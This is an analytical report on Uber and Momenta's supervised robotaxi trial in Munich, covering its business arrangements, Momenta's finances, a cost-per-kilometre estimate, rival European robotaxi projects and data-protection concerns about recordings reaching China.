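Uber and Momenta have not disclosed who owns or maintains the Munich cars, or who employs the safety drivers. By the rough estimate below, a car with a safety driver costs about twice as much per paid kilometre as its operator could earn at normal Uber prices, while a remotely supervised car might just cover its costs.

### Who does what in Munich

Uber runs the app, keeps the interest list and matches passengers with cars. Rides are free, but Uber would collect any fare. Momenta provides the driving system and holds the test permit. The two companies announced this division of work in May 2025, when they spoke of combining Uber's network with Momenta's technology.

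A robotaxi service also needs someone to buy, insure, charge, clean and repair the cars, and to put a safety driver in each one. Neither Monika nor Schock names a company for any of these jobs.

Based on the test permit, Momenta or its German subsidiary is probably the keeper of the cars, responsible for insuring them and paying their running costs. A keeper does not have to own the cars, so Momenta could lease them from a carmaker. It could also pay a local garage to maintain them and hire the safety drivers through an agency. In its half-year filing, Momenta includes the operation of test fleets in its research and development expenses and says that this spending rose in the first half of 2026. It does not break the figure down by city.

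In other cities, Momenta works with a local operator. Its partner in Shanghai is EnjoyGo, the ride-hailing business of the Chinese carmaker SAIC. According to Gasgoo's *SAIC Mobility, Momenta to co-launch mass-production-based Robotaxi fleet in Shanghai*, the two have been developing a robotaxi service since 2021. In Abu Dhabi, Momenta works with Mercedes-Benz and the mobility company Lumo. Uber took on the cleaning, repairs and other depot work for Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers can get them through the Uber app.

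Any of these arrangements would be possible in Munich. Momenta may not need a local operator yet, because a handful of test cars can share one workshop and a few chargers. For a service with hundreds of cars, it would need a local operator or its own depot.

Uber and Momenta have not disclosed their financial terms either. Once passengers pay, those terms will determine who loses money when a car stands idle. If Uber paid Momenta a fixed amount per car per day, Uber would carry that risk. If the companies split each fare, both would earn less on a quiet day. If Uber or an investor bought the cars and paid Momenta a licence fee for the software, the buyer would carry most of the risk.

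### Why Uber uses many suppliers

Uber sold its self-driving division to the American developer Aurora in December 2020, less than three years after the crash in Tempe, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Since then it has relied on other companies' technology. Its partners include WeRide and Pony.ai from China, Wayve from Britain, and Volkswagen, as well as Autobrains in Munich.

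The Munich service has an operator behind the wheel, which is typical of how these partnerships start. Motional's service on the Uber app in Las Vegas began the same way, but Motional announced that it expected to go driverless by the end of the same year. Uber and Momenta have not made that commitment for Munich.

Uber saves a great deal of money by buying the technology instead of developing it. Momenta alone spent 1.16 billion yuan (about $170 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026. Using several suppliers also gives Uber some protection if one of them fails. A ride-hailing company that depended on Cruise's cars would have lost its whole robotaxi business when General Motors gave up Cruise. A developer with a permit in one country may not get one in another, so a company that wants to operate worldwide probably needs more than one developer.

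According to S&P Global (2026), Uber aims to offer robotaxis in at least 15 cities by the end of 2026, about half of them in the United States. The new cities include Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid and Zurich, and a pilot with Nissan and Wayve is planned for Tokyo. S&P Global also reports a target of 100,000 self-driving vehicles by 2027. That target seems distant given that Waymo, the most experienced operator, recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June 2026, less than 4% of that number.

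A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis at $200,000 each would cost $20 billion. Uber avoids this expense in its traditional business because drivers or hire-car firms supply the vehicles. S&P Global expects Uber's operating costs to fall as its robotaxi fleet matures, but it counts ownership and maintenance among the costs Uber will have to bear. Uber may still have to pay for cars when another company supplies the software. In a project with Lucid and the software company Nuro, for example, it has agreed to buy cars itself or have fleet partners buy them.

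### What each company risks

Uber's biggest commercial risk is that a supplier will no longer need it. Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week, and in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix passengers order them in Waymo's own app. Waymo therefore supplies Uber in some cities and competes with it in others. If Waymo opens in Munich with its own app, it will compete with Uber there too. Momenta has no comparable customer app in Germany, so it is a less risky partner for now.

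Uber also puts its name on a service without controlling its most important part, the driving software. If the KBA suspended Momenta's permit, Uber could not switch to its own software to keep the cars running. News reports would name Uber if a car injured someone, regardless of who was responsible under the contract.

Momenta risks becoming interchangeable with other developers, because the passengers are Uber's customers and Uber can assign them to a human driver or another developer's car. If Autobrains offered similar quality at a lower price, Uber could move its orders to Autobrains without most passengers noticing. Momenta limits this risk by working with other platforms, including Grab in Southeast Asia.

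Whether Uber or Momenta has the stronger bargaining position will depend mainly on how many developers manage to run driverless cars in Europe. If five succeed, they will compete for access to Uber's customers, and Uber can press for low prices. If only one succeeds, it can demand a large share of the fare or set up its own app.

### Uber's stake and Momenta's listing

Uber also owns shares in Momenta and bought more when Momenta went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 July 2026. The share allocation results list 397,600 new shares for SMB Holding Corporation, an Uber subsidiary that already held shares (Momenta, 2026). At the issue price of HK$295.60, the new shares cost HK$117.5 million, or about $15 million.

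The new shares represent 0.17% of the company and add to Uber's earlier holding. A purchase this small gives Uber no control, especially as holders of shares with extra votes control Momenta. It lets Uber profit a little if Momenta does well, including in cities where Momenta works with Uber's competitors. Mercedes-Benz, which has a similar interest as a customer, bought 662,680 shares in the same offering as a cornerstone investor, meaning that it committed to buy in advance and cannot sell these shares for a set period. Uber was not a cornerstone investor, so that restriction does not apply to its new shares.

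TechNode (2026) reports that the Singaporean state fund GIC and the fund company Fidelity International each committed $100 million. Private investors in Hong Kong applied for 414 times as many shares as were first set aside for them. The offering valued the company at about HK$69.6 billion ($8.9 billion).

Momenta raised HK$5.89 billion in its Hong Kong IPO, or HK$5.66 billion after expenses. Davis Polk's *Momenta HK$6.78 billion Hong Kong IPO*, by a law firm that advised Momenta, gives a higher figure because it assumes that the banks would use an option to have Momenta issue 15% more shares. Momenta (2026) announced on 2 August that the option had lapsed. The share price had fallen below the issue price, and the bank responsible for supporting it had bought shares on the market for as little as HK$242.20.

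Momenta wants to spend 60% of the net proceeds on research and development and 20%, or HK$1.13 billion (about $145 million), on its robotaxi business. Three quarters of the robotaxi share is for expanding and running Level 4 fleets in China and selected foreign markets, and the rest is for permits, compliance and market development. Momenta expects to have spent the money by the end of 2030. It has not allocated a specific amount to Munich.

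### How Momenta earns its money

Momenta sells its driving software to carmakers, which pay for its development and for licences to use it. Momenta's revenue rose from 743 million yuan in 2023 to 2.41 billion yuan in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Self-driving firm Momenta opens $752mn Hong Kong IPO* (2026), Momenta currently makes its money from this business, which also helps fund the robotaxis.

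In the first half of 2026, Momenta's revenue grew by 76% to 1.60 billion yuan (about $235 million). Development work for carmakers and other customers brought in 62% of it and licences 38%. The filing has no separate line for robotaxis, so outsiders cannot tell what they earn or cost. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services, was 73% of revenue. That margin is typical for a software company but far higher than a company that buys and runs cars could expect, which gives Momenta a reason to let partners own the fleets.

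Momenta lost 16.5 billion yuan in the same half-year, more than ten times its revenue. Almost all of the loss came from an accounting rule. Before the listing, many investors held preferred shares, which they could return for cash under certain conditions, so Momenta had to treat these shares as debt. As the company's value rose, the debt grew by 16.3 billion yuan, and this increase counted as a loss although no money left the company. The listing turned the preferred shares into ordinary ones, so this kind of loss will not recur.

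Excluding this effect, share-based pay and listing expenses, Momenta reports a loss of 14 million yuan, compared with 416 million a year earlier. That figure includes 182 million yuan in other gains, mainly from financial investments and exchange rates, which have nothing to do with selling software. Without them, the adjusted loss would have been about 196 million yuan. Momenta also used 381 million yuan in its day-to-day operations. It had 10.3 billion yuan in cash and similar reserves even before the listing, so it can afford to run a free trial in Munich for years.

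Momenta's stated plans for Munich have become more cautious. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the company planned to start commercial robotaxi services in Munich and Abu Dhabi that year, subject to permits and its partners' plans. In its half-year filing, Momenta still promised commercial operation in Abu Dhabi and Shanghai in 2026, but for Munich it said only that it was speeding up its work with Uber. It also planned to have "hundreds of robotaxis" in service at home and abroad by the end of the year, but has not disclosed how many of these are for Munich.

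### The cost of a paid kilometre

The main running costs of a robotaxi fit into a short formula:

c = K/D + e + s/(n·v)

c is the cost per paid kilometre. K is the fixed cost of one car per year, and D is the number of paid kilometres it drives in that time. e is the cost of energy and wear per paid kilometre. s is the hourly cost of one supervising person, n is the number of cars that person looks after, and v is the number of paid kilometres per car and hour. With a safety driver on board, n is 1.

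Uber and Momenta have published none of these figures for Munich. In the example below, the price of the car is a published estimate and the other figures are assumptions.

- **Fixed costs:** The University of St. Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $200,000 per robotaxi. At an assumed 1.15 dollars per euro, $200,000 is about €174,000. Spread over five years, this comes to €35,000 a year. Financing adds about €4,000, insurance €6,000, and parking, cleaning, inspections and mobile data €15,000. K is therefore €60,000.
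- **Distance:** The car is in service for 5,000 hours a year, or almost 14 hours a day. It drives 20 kilometres an hour on average, including waiting time, and has a paying passenger for 12 of them. So v is 12 and D is 60,000.
- **Energy and wear:** Electricity, tyres and repairs cost 12 cents for every kilometre driven. Because the car drives five kilometres for every three that someone pays for, e is 20 cents.
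- **Staff:** A safety driver earns €20 an hour. Social insurance, holidays and sick leave raise the cost to about €30 for each hour on duty. A technical supervisor, who needs a technical qualification, costs €50.

With a safety driver, the result is

c = 60,000/60,000 + 0.20 + 30/(1 × 12) = €3.70

The safety driver accounts for €2.50 of this, about two thirds. If one technical supervisor looks after ten cars instead, the result is

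c = 60,000/60,000 + 0.20 + 50/(10 × 12) = €1.62

The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | With a safety driver | One supervisor for ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3.70 | €1.62 |
| Staff cost 20% more | €4.20 | €1.70 |
| The car costs €60,000 instead of €174,000 | €3.28 | €1.19 |
| The car has a paying passenger for 6 km an hour instead of 12 | €7.40 | €3.23 |

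The number of cars per person affects the cost most at first. Going from one safety driver per car to one supervisor for three cars lowers the cost from €3.70 to €2.59, even though the supervisor is paid more. Going from ten cars per supervisor to 30 saves only another 28 cents. By then most of the cost comes from the car itself, and the important factor is how much of the day it carries paying passengers. If it drives as far but carries passengers for half as many kilometres, every cost per paid kilometre doubles.

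The number of cars per supervisor, n, also has a practical limit. Suppose each car needs help for three minutes an hour, at random times. A supervisor with ten cars would be busy half the time. When one car needed help, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine needed it at the same moment. The car would have to wait, possibly in the middle of a junction. If three supervisors shared 30 cars, the chance that all of them were busy would fall to about 18%. Large fleets therefore need fewer supervisors per car than small ones, so a service that starts with a few cars in the north of Munich is at a disadvantage.

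The price of the car is the least certain of the larger assumptions. The St. Gallen figure comes from a 2024 publication, and Chinese robotaxis can be much cheaper. Baidu put the price of its RT6 at about 200,000 yuan, or €26,000. Sun told S&P Global that developers need to build on mass-produced vehicles rather than one-off prototypes to keep costs down. A car for Germany would also have to meet European rules and include the backup parts needed for driverless operation, so €60,000 may be optimistic, and a service with safety drivers would not be cheap even at that price.

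### How the cost compares with Munich fares

As a rough assumption, an ordinary six-kilometre trip in Munich costs about €22 by taxi and €17 with UberX, though Uber's prices change with demand.

After 19% value-added tax, €14.29 of the €17 fare would remain. If Uber kept a quarter of that for finding the passenger, the operator of the car would get €10.71, or €1.79 per kilometre.

A robotaxi with a safety driver would cost €22.20 for the same trip, so the operator would lose about €11.50. Running the car with a safety driver costs €44.40 an hour. At €1.79 per kilometre, it would need almost 25 paid kilometres an hour to cover that, but it drives only 20 kilometres an hour in total, so more customers could not close the gap. A higher fare would help, but few passengers would pay more than a taxi fare to ride in an automated car that still needs a person on board.

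With one supervisor for ten cars, the trip would cost €9.70 and leave the operator about €1. That €1 would also have to cover Momenta's software, which the formula leaves out. The margin would disappear if the car drove fewer than about 11 paid kilometres an hour, rather than the 12 assumed here. The service would make good money on a rainy Friday evening but might not on a Tuesday morning. With a cheaper car, at €60,000, about €3.60 would remain from each trip.

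These figures are for a busy commercial service. The trial probably costs much more per kilometre because only selected customers can ride and the cars also have to drive for testing. If the assumed fleet of 20 cars each covered 200 kilometres a day, the trial would cost about €3.6 million a year, with safety drivers accounting for about 60% of that. If each car carried passengers for only three kilometres in every hour it operated, each free six-kilometre ride would cost almost €100 to provide.

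Momenta can afford such costs for a trial. It plans to spend about €95 million of its listing proceeds on robotaxi fleets, or €21 million a year until the end of 2030. Running 20 cars in Munich would use about a sixth of that. But at German costs, the whole amount would be enough to run only about 120 cars with safety drivers. To run a much larger fleet in cities like Munich, Momenta needs partners that pay for the cars, or permission to operate without safety drivers.

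## How far other robotaxi projects in Munich and Europe have got

In Zagreb, robotaxis have carried passengers without a safety driver since September 2026. The services in Munich, Hamburg and London opened with someone in the car to take over. Permits explain part of the difference, so having a safety driver does not prove that a service's software is worse. Two other projects have also chosen Munich. Waymo has brought its first cars to the city. Uber's second project, with the Israeli company Autobrains, has only been announced, as far as is known.

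### Waymo's plans for Munich

Waymo announced on 25 August 2026 that it was coming to Munich, its first location in the European Union. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) describes three stages. Staff first drive the cars by hand and record the streets for high-definition maps. Next, the system drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Finally, Waymo aims to open a commercial driverless service to the public towards the end of 2027.

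Waymo founded a German subsidiary in Munich in May, the blogger Mario Herger reports in *Waymo To Start Testing in Munich* (2026). A month after the announcement, someone photographed a Waymo car with a safety driver in one of the city's tunnels, according to Herger's *First Waymo Spotted in Munich* (2026). The photograph does not show whether the driver or the system was steering. Waymo needs a KBA test permit for the second stage, and it is unclear whether it has one.

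In September the company also teamed up with the Munich-based insurer Allianz. ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) reports that Waymo is probably preparing a service in Berlin as well.

Citing Business Insider, Kirstaedter writes in *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* that Waymo will start in Munich with a small fleet of upgraded Jaguar I-Pace electric cars. She adds that London residents complained in June about the noise of Waymo's mapping cars, which kept driving back and forth in their streets.

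The planned opening would fall at the start of a Munich winter. In American cities with harsh winters, Waymo still keeps safety drivers on board because of snow and ice, according to Kirstaedter. It might therefore open in Munich with safety drivers, or keep the cars parked on snowy days. Waymo also has only about 16 months from its announcement to get the approvals for driverless operation, including a type of operating permit that the KBA had not issued to anyone by April 2026. The date is ambitious, even though Waymo has a far longer public crash record to support its application than any other company.

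### Uber's second Munich project

Uber and Autobrains announced their project on 1 June 2026 at a technology conference in Taipei. The cars will use a computing platform from the chipmaker Nvidia and drive at Level 4 in a defined area. The launch depends on approvals that were still pending at the time, according to dpa's *Uber to launch robotaxis in Munich with Israeli AI company* (2026).

Autobrains divides the driving task among specialised programs, which it calls agents, whereas Momenta's end-to-end model handles the whole task. One agent determines who has the right of way, another monitors pedestrians, and others handle jobs such as changing lanes. A higher-level system combines their results and makes the decision.

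If such a car failed to give way to a cyclist, engineers could check whether the right-of-way agent had made the mistake or the higher-level system had ignored a correct result. That is harder with an end-to-end model. But separate programs can lose details when they pass information to each other, which is one reason Momenta and others moved away from them. There are no road results yet to show whether traceable mistakes or preserved details matter more in Munich.

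Autobrains wants its system to fit production cars from many manufacturers, such as Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen. When the companies announced the project in June, they did not say which models they would use, who would run the fleet, whether safety drivers would be on board, where the cars would drive or when the tests would start. Kirstaedter's article, published almost three months later, contained no newer information.

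### Hamburg

Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA opened its self-driving service to selected Hamburg residents on 15 July 2026, four months before the Munich trial. Passengers travelling in the same direction share an ID. Buzz electric van. Otherwise the terms are similar to Munich's, with free rides, prior registration, fixed stops and a safety driver.

MOIA has disclosed more about its Hamburg trial than Uber and Momenta have about theirs in Munich. The first rides covered parts of Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek, according to APA's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). Popa's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026) gives the initial fleet as up to five vans and the area as about four square miles (10 square kilometres), little more than 1% of the city. MOIA planned to expand to ten vans and 14 square miles (36 square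 kilometres).

By 3 December, more than 1,000 residents could book a ride and MOIA was using ten vans, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. Many people were probably still waiting, because several thousand had joined the waiting list by July.

Hamburg's public transport company, Hochbahn, has ten self-driving vans of its own, made by Holon. It wants to carry employees from January 2027 and selected customers after that. Both fleets belong to a research project called Alike, whose original budget was €52 million, half of it from the federal government. That is €2.6 million for each of the 20 vans, although the project also has to develop a booking system for public transport. Alike was due to end in October 2026 but now runs until the end of June 2027.

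MOIA also started late. It had originally promised passenger rides from mid-2025, and a spokesman told APA that there had been some before July 2026, but not for the public. Hamburg wanted the technology and had federal money for it, but the city has become more cautious too. In 2023 its transport authority expected up to 10,000 self-driving vehicles there by 2030. It now expects a few hundred, according to a report in the newspaper Welt cited by APA.

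### Zagreb

In Zagreb, the Chinese developer Pony.ai supplies the driving system, the Croatian company Verne runs the fleet, and Uber brings in customers. The commercial service began in early April 2026 with safety drivers. On 10 September, the companies began carrying passengers without safety drivers on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters and the airport, according to *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (Sia, 2026).

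The Croatian report *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje robotaksijem u Zagrebu* (2026) says these rides have no safety operator anywhere in the car, so nobody supervises from the passenger seat either. Staff monitor the cars remotely, as Matanović writes in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (2026). Passengers book through the Uber app, but the driverless rides are still tests and not yet a commercial service. A single route is also much easier to prepare for than a whole district, because engineers can practise every junction on it. The companies want to extend driverless operation to Verne's entire area.

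Pony.ai and Verne went from a supervised service to driverless tests in just over five months. At that pace, the Munich trial would begin driverless tests in late April 2027. But the Croatian approvals evidently allow tests without a supervisor on site, which German law does not. Even if Momenta's software were as good as Pony.ai's, the Munich cars would first need an operating permit.

Pony.ai cannot simply take its cars to Germany either, because Croatia approved the rides under national rules that do not apply in other countries, as Popa explains in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (2026). This complicates an agreement with Uber for more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

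The Zagreb fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres by September. Even if it had no injury crashes, that distance would only show that its rate was below one per 67,000 kilometres, and safety drivers were on board for nearly all of it. Pony.ai's experience in China is more useful. The company says it has driven over 40 million kilometres without a safety operator, and it runs driverless commercial services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. German traffic would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a meaningful comparison. But Sia's report contains no crash figures for Pony.ai, and the two countries' figures would still have to be made comparable. For Momenta, the driverless distance is also missing.

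### London

Uber and the British developer Wayve have carried paying passengers in London since 3 September 2026. They began with a small number of Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars, according to the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

London's transport authority licensed Uber and Wayve's cars as private hire vehicles, the British category for cars that passengers book in advance. Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that this licence requires a licensed driver at the wheel who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. The rules for the driver are therefore much like those for Level 2, whatever the software can do. The licence also lets Uber and Wayve charge for rides, which German law, as currently interpreted, does not allow during tests.

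Since 15 May, companies have also been able to apply for a British permit that allows passenger trials with or without a safety driver. By 4 September, no company in London had completed the first stage of the application. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, told the Associated Press it was unclear how long the process would take. Waymo and Baidu were also preparing commercial services in the city.

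### Is Munich first?

The table below compares the projects. It is incomplete, because Baidu and the Chinese developer WeRide have other projects in Europe. The entries for Zagreb and London date from September, so those services may have changed since.

| Project | Date and source | Safety driver | Who may ride | Fare | Fleet and area | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Momenta, Munich | 18 Nov 2026, Monika | Yes | Selected Uber customers | Free | Fleet undisclosed; much of northern Munich | KBA test permit |
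| Waymo, Munich | 25 Sept 2026, Herger | Yes | Nobody yet | None yet | First cars; area undisclosed | Unclear |
| Uber and Autobrains, Munich | 1 June 2026, dpa | Undisclosed | Nobody yet | None yet | Undisclosed | Approvals pending |
| MOIA, Hamburg | 3 Dec 2026, Radio Hamburg | Yes | More than 1,000 registered residents | Free at launch | 10 vans; 10 km² at launch | Probably KBA test permit |
| Hochbahn and Holon, Hamburg | 3 Dec 2026, Radio Hamburg | Yes | Nobody yet; employees from January 2027 | None yet | 10 vans; area not given | Nationwide test permit |
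| Pony.ai and Verne, Zagreb, commercial service | 10 Sept 2026, Sia | Yes | Paying customers | Yes | Fleet not given; Verne's service area | Croatian approval |
| Pony.ai and Verne, Zagreb, driverless tests | 10 Sept 2026, Sia | No | Passengers on one route | Not commercial | Fleet not given; 22 km route | Croatian test approval |
| Wayve and Uber, London | 4 Sept 2026, Popa | Yes | Uber customers | Yes | Small fleet; area not given | Private hire licence |
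| Waymo, London | 3 Sept 2026, Associated Press | Unclear | Nobody yet | None yet | Not given | No permit for driverless passenger service |

The Munich trial is a first, as Monika claims, but only for the Uber app in Germany. Uber customers in Zagreb and London already had self-driving rides, and Hamburg residents could book self-driving vans through MOIA's app. Munich may also be the first German city where ordinary customers can order a self-driving car for themselves instead of sharing a van.

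A commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb, Croatia, had been running for more than four months when Kirstaedter's article appeared in August. The article's headline is therefore wrong that Waymo will launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich, unless it refers only to driverless ones. Zagreb had driverless robotaxis two weeks after the article appeared.

Zagreb had commercial robotaxis before London or Munich. The City of Munich's *The robotaxi provider Waymo is coming to Munich* is therefore also wrong to say that Waymo's service would make Munich only the second place in Europe to have them, alongside London. People will be driving the cars that Waymo soon puts on the streets, as the city explains, although it also calls them the "first driverless taxis".

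Hamburg had public rides before Munich, and far more is known about the fleet there and its users. Dernbach leaves Hamburg out, describing the German market as a race between Munich and Berlin.

Momenta's nationwide test permit does not set it apart either, as Holon has one for its shuttle.

Germany does not yet have a regular commercial operation of self-driving vehicles. Christian Hirte, a state secretary in the federal transport ministry, says Waymo is planning the first. Munich would be the first German city to have one if Waymo received all its approvals before anyone else, but Volkswagen might get there sooner.

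### Why the companies chose Munich

The companies give similar reasons for choosing Munich. Waymo calls the city a hub for car engineering and urban mobility. Uber and Autobrains cite its dense streets, the carmakers nearby and, above all, Germany's law on self-driving cars. The city itself also cites its research institutions, start-ups and technology companies.

The law applies equally in Hamburg, Berlin and Stuttgart, so it explains why a company would choose Germany but not why it would choose Munich. The carmakers are a better explanation for Munich, at least for Momenta and Autobrains. Both want to supply software for mass-produced cars, and a successful trial near BMW's headquarters is good advertising. Waymo has less to gain from this because it runs its own ride service. For Waymo, Munich's size, prosperity and many visitors are probably reason enough, though the company does not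 put it that way.

Political support may also have helped. Bavaria has promised to remove regulatory barriers, and its economy minister, Hubert Aiwanger, called Waymo's announcement a "milestone". Hamburg, by contrast, relied mainly on its own self-driving shuttles for years. Its transport authority invited eight outside developers to talks only on 4 November 2026, according to Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*. Waymo and Momenta already had cars in Munich by then.

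### What this means for German carmakers

German politicians present Waymo's arrival as good news for the car industry. Florian Herrmann, the head of the Bavarian State Chancellery, says it confirms Bavaria's reputation as a high-tech location. Hirte sees it as proof that the German market is attractive. But he also says that Europe must develop and operate such systems itself instead of only using them, which concedes that foreign companies are ahead.

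Carmakers could benefit by supplying the vehicles. Volkswagen plans to start series production of the self-driving ID. Buzz in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). The American developer May Mobility wants to put more than 10,000 self-driving ID. Buzz vans on the road worldwide by the end of 2031, according to *May Mobility lässt 10.000 ID. Buzz zu Robotaxis umbauen* (2026).

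In the pessimistic view, German companies will build the cars while American and Chinese companies earn most of the money. BMW is at the centre of this debate because robotaxis from both countries are now driving in its home city. The company says it wants to concentrate on private cars. Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a German car industry analyst, doubts this explanation and suspects less flattering reasons, according to Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026).

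BMW's explanation makes commercial sense for now. May Mobility's plan amounts to about 2,000 vans a year, less than a thousandth of the roughly 2.5 million cars BMW sells annually. Robotaxi fleets are also expensive to run, and by the estimates for Munich, a fleet without safety drivers would barely break even.

BMW has a sound reason to stay out of the taxi business, but whether it could enter is a separate question. It already buys driver assistance software from Momenta for some of its cars. Momenta's gross profit is 73% of its revenue, while for large carmakers the share is usually less than a quarter. If buyers come to choose cars mainly for how well they drive themselves, much of the profit could move to the software supplier, even if BMW never runs a robotaxi.

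BMW's bargaining position, like Uber's, would depend on how many suppliers succeed. If only one or two do, BMW would have to rely on companies that also supply its competitors.

Volkswagen shows that a German carmaker can run its own self-driving service, but the driving system in its MOIA vans comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company. Volkswagen therefore controls the vehicle and the service but not the software.

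## Street recordings, passenger data and Chinese software

Uber and Momenta have apparently not published a privacy notice for the Munich trial. Uber's general notices explain much of what happens to passengers' booking data, but little of what happens to recordings of people on the street. Momenta has not disclosed whether recordings from Munich go to China. The United States bans Chinese self-driving software from new cars, while the EU and Germany rely on data protection law and technical rules that apply to suppliers from every country.

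### The data of one trip

The table shows the main data from a trip. "Controller" is the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data.

| Data | Controller | Place of storage | Storage period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images with people and number plates | Probably Momenta or its German subsidiary | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Video from inside the car | Uber, for the video it collects; Momenta's role undisclosed | Undisclosed for Munich | No fixed period |
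| Booking and route | Uber | Undisclosed for Munich | Up to seven years |
| Driving logs | Probably Momenta or its German subsidiary | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

According to its privacy notice for passengers, Uber (2026) stores the date, time, distance and requested stops of each booking for seven years, or until the customer deletes the account if that is sooner. It generally deletes the data within 90 days of a deletion request, except in cases such as fraud or an open dispute. In Europe, the American parent company and its Dutch subsidiary Uber B.V. are joint controllers of this data.

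Uber also says in this notice that it will film anyone who rides in a self-driving car and may record sound, for example when a passenger contacts customer support. It puts an asterisk next to practices it does not use in the EU, and the cabin video has none. The Munich cars therefore probably have cabin cameras, but the notice covers Uber's services worldwide and does not confirm this. Uber may use the video to handle complaints, enforce its rules and train software. Its list of storage periods does not include cabin video.

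Uber shares data with the companies that provide self-driving rides, but does not say which data. An ordinary Uber driver gets the passenger's first name, rating and stops, while Momenta's car needs only the stops.

The cameras outside the car film far more people than the one inside. If the assumed fleet of 20 cars drove a total of 4,000 kilometres a day and passed 50 people per kilometre, it would film people 200,000 times a day. Momenta has not disclosed how much of this footage it keeps.

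A second notice, Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, covers ordinary cars with cameras that gather training material for Uber's self-driving partners. It excludes data from robotaxi bookings and rides, so neither notice seems to cover a pedestrian who walks past a Munich robotaxi. The second notice still suggests what Uber considers acceptable. Uber stores the European footage on servers in Europe, but may let partners in other countries access it. It encrypts the footage and forbids partners to identify anyone.

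Uber does not blur faces in this footage, because eye contact or a quick turn of the head can show that a pedestrian is about to cross. This is a good reason to keep faces in some training clips, but a weak reason to keep them in every recording. It does not apply to number plates, because the software can predict a car's movements without reading its plate.

The driving logs contain the car's position, speed, planned path and takeovers. Anyone who combines them with Uber's bookings can work out where a passenger went. The logs also show how quickly each safety driver reacts, which makes them sensitive data about employees.

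### What European law requires

Faces, number plates and logs that someone can link to a person are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Developers cannot ask every pedestrian a robotaxi films for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis, as Uber does for its camera cars. They must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that the interests of the people filmed do not outweigh it. A developer that needs only the unusual scenes but keeps all its footage would have trouble showing that it needs the data.

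People must also be able to find out who is filming them. In 2022 Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car with cameras that Austrian police had stopped near Salzburg. The car had no signs about the filming, and Volkswagen had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand or signed the required contract with the company that drove the car. The commissioner did not object to the research itself. The same duties apply to the Munich cars, but the launch coverage does not mention any signs.

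The right to see a recording or have it deleted is hard to use. BMW Group warns in its notice for test cars that it may be unable to find a person in its footage, because it does not identify the people it films. Passers-by can tell the BMW test driver on the spot that they object to being filmed. In a robotaxi, the safety driver has to keep watching the road, and a driverless car has no staff on board to take an objection.

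If two companies jointly decide how to use the recordings, they need an agreement on who answers such requests. MOIA's *Privacy Policy* mentions such an agreement for its test drives and says Mobileye also uses the video for its own purposes, but for details it refers readers to the privacy notice of Wayve, a different company. Uber and Momenta have not published comparable information about Munich.

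Section 1g of Germany's StVG requires the keeper of a Level 4 car to store data such as the car's position, speed, software status and any commands it receives from outside. This applies, for example, when the technical supervisor intervenes or after a crash or near miss. The KBA can demand these data and must delete them no later than three years after the car leaves service. The section is designed for regular operation, and its list of data does not include video, so it sets no time limit for keeping the street images.

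Neither the Bavarian nor the federal data protection authority appears to have commented publicly on the trial. It is unclear which authority would take the lead. The Bavarian authority supervises private companies in Bavaria, but Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam and Momenta's are in Böblingen, in Baden-Württemberg. The federal commissioner oversees the KBA. A Munich resident can complain to the Bavarian authority, which would pass the case on if necessary.

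In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without sufficient protection. Uber contested the decision.

### How recordings could reach the Chinese state

The first worry about Momenta is that the Chinese state could obtain its recordings. Momenta's developers work mainly in China, and its *Listing Documents* page gives addresses in Suzhou, Beijing and Shanghai. If engineers there can open footage from Munich, Chinese authorities can order them or their employer to hand it over. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The Chinese government says it does not ask companies to break other countries' laws.

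Momenta's corporate structure offers little protection from Chinese law, which still applies to the company's staff and servers in China. Momenta's German subsidiary reports in its 2024 accounts that it is included in the group accounts of Momenta Global Limited, a company in the Cayman Islands. Chinese companies have used such offshore parents for two decades to get around limits on foreign investment, according to the South China Morning Post.

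Robotaxis would add repeated, precisely timed pictures of the same places to what a foreign intelligence service can already learn about how Munich's streets look. BMW's headquarters are opposite the Olympiapark, its research centre is a short drive away, and the German army has barracks in the north of the city. If the operating area includes the streets around these sites, months of footage could show when prototypes leave the research centre or who regularly enters a barracks.

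The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to China because the European Commission has not recognised the country's data protection as adequate. Companies can still send data there using standard contract clauses, but must first check whether the recipient can comply with them under local law. Remote access also counts as a transfer, so the rules would apply if an employee of Momenta's Chinese company in Suzhou opened a video stored on a server in Frankfurt.

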